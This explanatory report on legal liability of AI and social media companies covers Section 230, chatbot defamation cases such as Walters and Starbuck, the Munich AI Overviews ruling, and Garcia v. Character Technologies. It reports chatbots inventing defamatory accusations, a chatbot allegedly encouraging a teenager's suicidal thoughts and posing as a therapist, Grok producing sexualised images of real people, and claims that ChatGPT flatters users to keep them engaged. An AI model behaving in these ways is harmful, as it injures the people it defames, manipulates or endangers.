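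(b) An AI search engine accurately summarises the post. The falsehood came from the blogger, so the company can argue that it made no material contribution. Lund can answer that the company's model wrote the sentence, and *Bouck* gives her some support, though the tool in that case had allegedly added false claims to the scammers' message. The company probably has the better argument if its summary attributes the accusation to the blog and adds nothing. A narrower *Gonzalez* ruling could have mattered most here, since Robertson warned that courts might then hold an engine responsible simply for summarising.

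(c) There is no blog, and the model invents the accusation. Nobody else provided the information, so the company has very little basis for claiming protection. It could try to argue that the chatbot is itself the other "information content provider". The law professor Eugene Volokh, in a 2023 paper that Reason quotes, objected that giving AI companies immunity for libellous output would leave the victim with nobody to sue. Lund can already overcome a Section 230 defence but would still have to prove defamation, so a narrower law would have made no difference to Lund.

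(d) A user coaxes the accusation out of the model with leading prompts. If the user typed the accusation and only asked the model to polish it, the unlawful part came from the user, and the company can argue that it supplied a neutral tool. If the user kept pressing for scandal and the model came up with the theft, the company helped create the accusation, whatever the user's motives. A narrower *Gonzalez* ruling would have affected this situation only indirectly, by making judges less willing to call such a tool neutral. Lund would also have a more practical problem, because a user who worked hard to extract a lie probably does not believe it and may be the only person who saw it.

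### What has decided the defamation suits

OpenAI won *Walters v. OpenAI* in a Georgia court on 19 May 2025, partly because the journalist who read ChatGPT's false claim did not believe it. He had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun rights group, and it falsely replied that Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzling the group's money. The journalist was suspicious and found within 90 minutes that the claim was false.

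According to Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, the judge rejected the claim on three grounds. A reasonable reader in the journalist's position, who had seen OpenAI's warnings, would not have taken the answer as fact. Walters had no evidence that OpenAI was negligent, let alone that it acted with actual malice, meaning that it knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was. He also admitted he had suffered no actual damages. Goldman thinks a case this weak offers few lessons, but notes that if warnings are enough to defeat liability, similar lawsuits will fail.

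The next major ruling instead favored the plaintiff. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Google in Delaware over 22 outputs from its AI tools, which included false accusations of sexual assault and invented criminal convictions. Google did not contend that the outputs were true. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Meghan Adams (2026) refused to dismiss the case on 24 July. She distinguished *Walters* because the judge in that case had ruled after seeing the evidence, including what the warnings said and who saw them. Starbuck also claimed to have alerted Google's legal department before the outputs appeared, which could help him prove actual malice.

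Starbuck is still far from winning. At this stage, Delaware courts require only that a claim could conceivably succeed, and some of his allegations are odd. For example, he says that Google's AI admitted giving false information about him to 2,843,917 users. He also says it admitted that Google's engineers had deliberately biased the model against him. Google suggested that manipulative prompts had produced the second admission, but Adams would not assume so before the parties had exchanged evidence. A court may therefore have to examine the user's prompts in detail before it can decide who is responsible for an answer.

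Neither decision was based on Section 230. In *Walters*, OpenAI argued early on that ChatGPT is a tool, not a publisher, and that nobody had believed the claim, according to Law360's *OpenAI Must Face Defamation Suit From Ga. Radio Host*. Google's motion against Starbuck relied on publication, malice and damages. Pete Furlong, a researcher who worked on a case against the chatbot company Character.AI, told Nolan that by not raising Section 230 there, the company had in a way recognised that the defence would probably fail. That is plausible, though a company may also prefer to win on other grounds rather than risk an unfavourable precedent. *Can AI Libel You?* (Volokh and Bambauer, 2026) also treats Section 230 as not protecting AI-generated content.

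A third suit, by the Minnesota company Wolf River Electric, may test damages better than *Walters* did. The company says false statements by Google cost it $24.7 million in 2024. In January 2026 a federal judge found that Google had waited too long to move the case out of state court, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog. As of late 2025, no US court had awarded damages for defamation by a chatbot, The Verge reported, citing The Wall Street Journal.

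### The Munich ruling on AI Overviews

A German court has already held Google directly responsible for an AI summary. On 28 May 2026 a regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), ordered Google to stop making several false claims about two related publishing companies in AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with its search results. The search had combined the name Verlagshaus24 with the German word for a scam, which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The overview's answer was yes, and it described subscription traps and frequent name changes. It had mixed up the publishers with unrelated companies, and its first listed source was a law firm's warning that did not mention the publishers.

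Google argued that the links showed users that the content came from other sites, and that users know they must check AI answers. The court instead treated the overview as Google's own statement because the AI had evaluated and arranged the results in its own words and, above all, because the overview contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. Germany's highest civil court had limited liability for search results and autocomplete, the two services to which Miers had compared ChatGPT. It did so partly because people could not sensibly use the internet without search engines. The Munich judges said people can manage without AI summaries. They also shared Volokh's concern about leaving victims without a remedy, since the linked sites had never made the accusation.

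The court's reasoning fits quite well with how Section 230 treats an invented accusation, but the publishers had an easier case to make than Walters did. They wanted an injunction, which does not require proof of fault under German law. They had also complained to Google by email and through its online form, so the judges did not have to decide whether the duty to check begins only after a warning. It is less clear how the court would have ruled on an accurate summary, because it relied mostly on the claims that Google's AI had added.

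Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, finds similar reasoning in rulings from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm, and says the Hamm case can go to the Federal Court of Justice. The Munich ruling is not final either. Connor reported for the German broadcaster DW that Google planned to appeal.

### Bills to exclude AI

In 2023 Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal tried to settle the question in the United States with the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act. It would have denied AI companies immunity for content their systems generate, but Senator Ted Cruz's objection blocked it, Nolan reports. Hawley has continued to call for full repeal of Section 230. The sunset bills now before Congress could also end any protection the law gives AI companies, along with everyone else's.

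Reason opposes a blanket exclusion of generative AI from Section 230. It argues that responsibility depends on the application, the user's prompts and the developer's safeguards, and that smaller companies might judge the legal risks too great. Hawley's bill would have changed little for accusations that a model invents. It would have mattered more for accurate summaries of false sources, because a company could no longer use Section 230 to argue that the falsehood came from somebody else.

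## How are companies being sued despite Section 230?

Many recent lawsuits against social media companies are about features the companies built, such as endless feeds, or their public statements about safety, rather than about users' posts. Suits over features are usually product-defect claims, in which plaintiffs argue that the maker sold something dangerous, like a car with bad brakes, or failed to warn people about the danger. Lawyers have since brought similar claims against chatbot makers.

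### Blaming the design

Plaintiffs try to avoid Section 230 by bringing product-defect claims, which rely on a manufacturer's duty to make a reasonably safe product rather than a publisher's responsibility for what it carries. The Ninth Circuit accepted this approach in 2021 in *Lemmon v. Snap*, which concerned a Snapchat filter that displayed how fast a user was travelling. OPB's *Verdicts against Meta and Google may bring a new era* (2026) says the filter was involved in deadly car crashes and that Snapchat settled in 2023. The filter was a fairly easy example because the danger came from driving fast to record a high speed, regardless of what else was in the picture.

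An endless feed is harder to separate from its content, since nobody would keep scrolling through an empty one. But Judge Carolyn Kuhl, who handled the Los Angeles cases against Meta and other companies, reasoned that a company can be liable for harm from infinite scroll itself, even if the feature also kept a user looking at harmful posts (Tech Policy Press, *Platform Design Litigation Yields Historic Verdicts Against Meta and Google*). Massachusetts's highest court took a similar view of Instagram on 10 April 2026 (Law360, *Massachusetts High Court Rejects Section 230 Defense In Instagram Addiction Suit*, 2026).

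Critics think this distinction is artificial. EFF argues that features designed to connect users cannot be separated from what those users say, and that courts have repeatedly protected such features for that reason. It also worries that weakening protection for Meta and Google would also weaken it for speakers the public likes.

Under a Ninth Circuit test that helps with some of these disputes, Section 230 bars a claim if the company could meet the alleged duty only by monitoring what its users post. A site can fix a faulty age check without reading posts, but it can't limit how many dieting videos it shows teenagers without checking what the videos contain. The federal judge overseeing thousands of suits against Meta and its rivals has divided the claims in roughly this way. She let many proceed but found that Section 230 was "a fairly significant limitation", because many of the disputed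 features involved publishing other people's content. Judges therefore still have to apply Section 230 to each feature, even when plaintiffs argue that a product's design is at fault.

### The verdicts against Meta and YouTube

Two juries found against Meta in March 2026. The first case, brought by New Mexico, was mainly about deception. On 24 March the jury decided that Meta had misled consumers about how safe its platforms were for children, and awarded $375 million in civil penalties under the state's Unfair Practices Act, according to the law firm Hollingsworth LLP.

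In *Meta's reckoning over kids safety is in the hands of two juries* (2026), Feiner and Robertson described the closing arguments in a state's case against Meta. State investigators had set up decoy accounts posing as minors, and adults sent them friend requests and sexual messages. The operation led to three arrests. The state's lawyer, Linda Singer, told jurors that her complaint was about Meta's misrepresentations of what it knew, not the nature of the content. Meta's lawyer, Kevin Huff, cited Section 230 several times and said there was no evidence that anyone had seen any of the 42 statements the state called misleading. The penalties could have passed $2 billion if the jury had imposed the maximum of $5,000 for every teenage user in the state.

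Reason's *A Jury Hit Meta With a $375 Million Verdict* (2026) quotes Mike Masnick, the editor of Techdirt, as saying the judge should easily have thrown out the case under Section 230. The state has a good answer based on the law's wording, because Meta's safety promises were its own words. But Masnick's complaint has some basis, because much of the evidence concerned what other users had sent to children.

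The Los Angeles case was a more typical product-defect claim. The plaintiff, a 19-year-old known as K.G.M., said that Instagram and YouTube were negligently designed, that their owners had given no proper warning, and that she had become addicted and suffered mental health problems. On 25 March the jury found Meta and Google liable for $3 million in compensation and another $3 million in punitive damages. The sum is tiny for either company, but the verdict matters because this was a "bellwether" trial, which lawyers use to estimate what a large group of similar cases is worth.

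### Robertson on who will bear the cost

In *Meta's legal defeat could be a victory for children, or a loss for everyone*, published on 28 March 2026, Robertson called both verdicts surprising, because Section 230 and the First Amendment usually stop such suits, but also inevitable, because a few widely disliked companies now dominate the web and the harm they cause is often tangible. Robertson cautioned that each case depended on very specific facts, so other companies could not learn from the verdicts exactly what to change.

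Carrie Goldberg, whose suit against Grindr had failed, was the most hopeful. She told Robertson that the California case was the first in which social media had faced a jury over specific personal injuries, and called it "the dawn of a new era". To describe the best possible outcome, Robertson cited a New York Times essay by the journalist Julia Angwin, who wanted companies to change "toxic" features such as infinite scrolling, beauty filters that encourage body dysmorphia, and algorithms that favour shocking and crude material.

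Eric Goldman saw serious legal danger for social media companies. He said such novel claims had reached juries because judges had not given the companies much benefit of the doubt. He also pointed out that New York and California had passed laws against "addictive" feeds for teenagers, so winning on appeal would not restore the old situation.

The article's worst case came from Masnick, who argued that people could now sue small social networks, under a vague standard of harm, for letting users post and read speech that the First Amendment protects. He was also alarmed that New Mexico had counted end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and recipient read a message, among the ways Meta had harmed children. Meta had said earlier in March that it was dropping the feature from Instagram. That was before the verdict, so at most the pressure of litigation influenced the decision. Platformer's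 *Can you have child safety and Section 230, too?* shares Masnick's concern about privacy but calls encryption "at best tangential" to the New Mexico case.

Blake Reid, a law professor at the University of Colorado, took a position between the two camps. He thought the harms were obvious and that it was important that courts had recognised them, but found it hard to predict what would follow. He expected companies to look for "cold, calculated" ways to reduce their liability while changing as little of their business as possible. He agreed that small platforms faced a risk, but was not convinced it was worse than the trouble they already have competing with giants that collect huge amounts of data.

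Reid, Goldman and Masnick all feared that marginalised people would suffer. Goldman expected stronger efforts to ban children from social media, which would isolate LGBTQ teenagers and autistic children who find it easier to express themselves online. Robertson took this seriously, reasoning that losing access to Instagram, unlike losing access to cigarettes, could harm teenagers. Even research that finds social media can hurt adolescents has linked moderate use to better well-being.

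Robertson also doubted that redesign would help much, because harassment and eating disorder communities flourished online before modern recommendation algorithms. That is a fair caution, but it doesn't show that the algorithms add nothing to the harm, and a plaintiff like K.G.M. only has to prove that the design injured her. Robertson concluded that the appeal of punishing Meta was obvious, but "what it will mean for everyone else is much less clear".

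### The appeals and the Ninth Circuit

Meta and Google both said they would appeal. On 4 June Meta asked the Los Angeles judge to throw out the verdict under Section 230, arguing that K.G.M. was addicted to other people's content rather than to the platforms (Varona, 2026, *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*). EFF makes the same objection to the design theory in general.

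The Ninth Circuit's ruling of 10 August came in the separate federal cases, in which states, school districts and individuals are suing Meta and other companies. The trial judge had let many claims continue, and Meta wanted to appeal at once. A defendant normally has to wait for the final judgment. A narrow exception covers defendants who have a right not to stand trial at all, because a trial would destroy that right before any appeal could protect it. Meta argued that Section 230 gives it such a right, citing the clause that "no cause of action may be brought" under an inconsistent state law.

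The court disagreed, in an opinion available in full on FindLaw. Judge Nguyen wrote that Congress might have added those words to cover suits that seek injunctions rather than damages. She noted that Congress says so plainly when it wants to spare someone a trial, as it did in an antitrust law that mentions the burden of "discovery and trial". Earlier Ninth Circuit opinions had sometimes called Section 230 an immunity from suit, but she considered that loose language on a question the court had never examined. The Tenth Circuit had reached the same conclusion in 2016.

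Meta's appeal had two further problems. The trial judge had said she might reconsider the Section 230 question later, so her decision was not conclusive. And a court cannot apply Section 230 without studying what the plaintiffs allege, so the question is not separate from the merits.

The ruling left open whether Section 230 covers design claims. Even EPIC, a privacy group that had supported the plaintiffs and called the decision a blow to the companies, says so in *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can’t Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026). The court also refused to delay the first federal trial, and jury selection was due to begin in Oakland two days after the ruling, according to The Next Web's *The Ninth Circuit let 2,400 addiction lawsuits proceed without touching Section 230* (2026). With 2,400 suits pending, a company could face many jury trials before an appeals court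 decided whether the claims were allowed.

Meta settled with state attorneys general later that month for $18 billion. The timing suggests that the ruling put pressure on Meta, but does not prove it. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, complained that the deal left out protections his state had already won (Gioino, 2026, *Meta’s $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections*).

Those protections came from the second phase of the New Mexico case, which Judge Bryan Biedscheid decided without the jury. He ordered Meta to pay $567 million on top of the jury's $375 million (PBS, *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*). He also ordered warnings, restrictions on AI chatbots, and a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18. The order covers only children in New Mexico and sets no deadline for the changes (Education Week, 2026). Meta says it will appeal.

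These results give some support to the doubts in Robertson's article. In *Meta settles in landmark child safety trial*, the children's rights group 5Rights Foundation says that many of the changes in the settlement limit teenagers' access, while a chronological feed and the ability to turn off autoplay remain optional. That is close to what Reid and Goldman predicted, though the limits are still far from a ban, and even New Mexico's allows about three hours a day.

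### Garcia v. Character Technologies

People who sue over a chatbot have less need to separate design from content, because the company's model generates the content. Politico's *The lawsuits that could give AI its 'Big Tobacco' moment* points out that this also weakens any Section 230 defence. The companies have therefore relied more on the First Amendment.

The first major test was *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after using Character.AI, a service where people talk to AI characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleged that he had become obsessed with a chatbot that encouraged his suicidal thoughts. She sued the company, its two founders and Google for product liability, negligence, wrongful death and deceptive trade practices.

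Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss the case on free speech grounds. It compared its chatbots to computer-controlled video game characters and to people on social networks, since courts have protected interactions with both. Verfassungsblog (2025), a blog on constitutional law, explains that the company also relied on its users' right to receive what the chatbots write.

On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway accepted that the company could assert its users' rights, according to Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot*, but she was "not prepared to hold that Character AI's output is speech" at that stage. Conway found the company's analogies incomplete, according to The Verge's *Are Character AI’s chatbots protected speech?* (2025). To benefit from the comparison with video games, the company had to show that its chatbots communicate ideas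 as video games do.

Conway left for later the question of whether the output was protected speech. Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group that worked on Garcia's case, says that the outputs are not protected because they lack human intention. The group adds that Conway drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's doubts, in *Moody v. NetChoice*, about algorithms that operate without human involvement.

Conway also had to consider whether a chatbot is a product at all. Courts do not usually treat words or ideas as products, and one had refused to hold the makers of the video game *Mortal Kombat* liable for allegedly addicting a player and inspiring a killing. But according to The Verge's report, nobody writes a chatbot's lines as directly as a game's dialogue. Some of Garcia's complaints also had little to do with particular sentences. For example, she said the service did not confirm users' ages or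 let them properly exclude indecent content. Conway also allowed claims that the characters had posed as real people, including licensed therapists, and had exchanged sexual messages with a minor. She dismissed a claim that the company had intentionally inflicted emotional distress.

Free speech groups objected to the order. Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy and Technology told The Verge that Conway's First Amendment analysis was "pretty thin", because a chatbot's answers are expressive and reflect its designers' editorial choices. She admitted that the questions were new and difficult. FIRE warned in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that without constitutional protection the government would have "almost limitless power" over what AI systems may tell people. EFF gave the example of a government that bans chatbots for criticising it.

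Garcia's supporters answered that speech requires a person who means something by it. The University of Colorado's technology law clinic, TLPC, made this argument in a brief supporting Garcia. Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for families suing Character.AI, calls the technology "purely a process of statistical correlation" in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*.

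Bergman's argument has some force against the claim that a chatbot expresses its maker's views, but it is weaker against users' right to receive information, which an analysis from the think tank AEI identifies as the key right in the case. A government that banned chatbots from discussing a war would restrict what people could learn, whether or not the software meant anything. Still, treating the output as speech would not have settled the case. MLex points out that the First Amendment has exceptions for some speech that causes physical harm, and a missing age check is not obviously speech.

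No appeals court answered these questions in Garcia's case, so Conway's order remains one trial judge's ruling on an early motion. Character Technologies asked for permission to appeal immediately, and FIRE supported the request (FIRE, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*). The company later settled (Stan, 2026, *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*). The deal reportedly also covered similar suits in Florida, New York, Colorado and Texas (midwesterncitizen, *When Chatbots Talk*).

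### When one company makes and hosts the content

In January 2026, users of the social network X prompted Grok, the chatbot from X's owner xAI, to make sexualised images of people. The same business generated and hosted the images. X can invoke Section 230 for hosting a fake nude that someone made with other software, but that defence is much weaker when Grok makes the picture. The user supplies a request and perhaps an ordinary photograph, but Grok adds the nudity, which is probably what makes the result unlawful. That looks like a material contribution, and the ruling in *Bouck v. Meta* supports this view. A victim could also bring a product-defect claim, arguing that a safe image tool would refuse to undress a real person.

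### Chatbot suits in late 2026

State governments, like families, are suing AI companies. Kentucky's suit against Character Technologies was the first by a state over an AI chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026). On 1 June Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI over ChatGPT's alleged failings, as NPR's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses* reports. Florida accuses the company of marketing ChatGPT as safe, including for children, and of aiding mass shooters.

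Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They filed separately, but they share lawyers and their complaints contain long identical passages, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety. They also say that ChatGPT flatters users and imitates human emotion to keep them engaged, and that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent. Iowa makes a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

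The states' main argument resembles the one that succeeded against Meta in New Mexico. Section 230 offers little defence against a claim about what OpenAI told parents, because those are the company's own statements. Proving that ChatGPT's answers are protected speech would not be enough to defeat that claim either. But nine state courts will now consider many of the same claims, and they may disagree.

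Private suits are increasing too. In the same week that the eight states sued, four people's cases against OpenAI were filed in a San Francisco court and a proposed class action over children's data in federal court. Tech Justice Law (2026), which helped bring the San Francisco cases, says one concerns the death of a 15-year-old. California has already combined many earlier suits into a single proceeding, much as it did with the social media cases that led to K.G.M.'s trial.

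Plaintiffs also have to overcome other defenses, as a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University shows. A widow says that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack that killed her husband. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. The widow replied that the First Amendment does not protect the company, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. If the judge agrees with OpenAI about the duty to warn, the case could end without a decision on whether ChatGPT's answers are speech.
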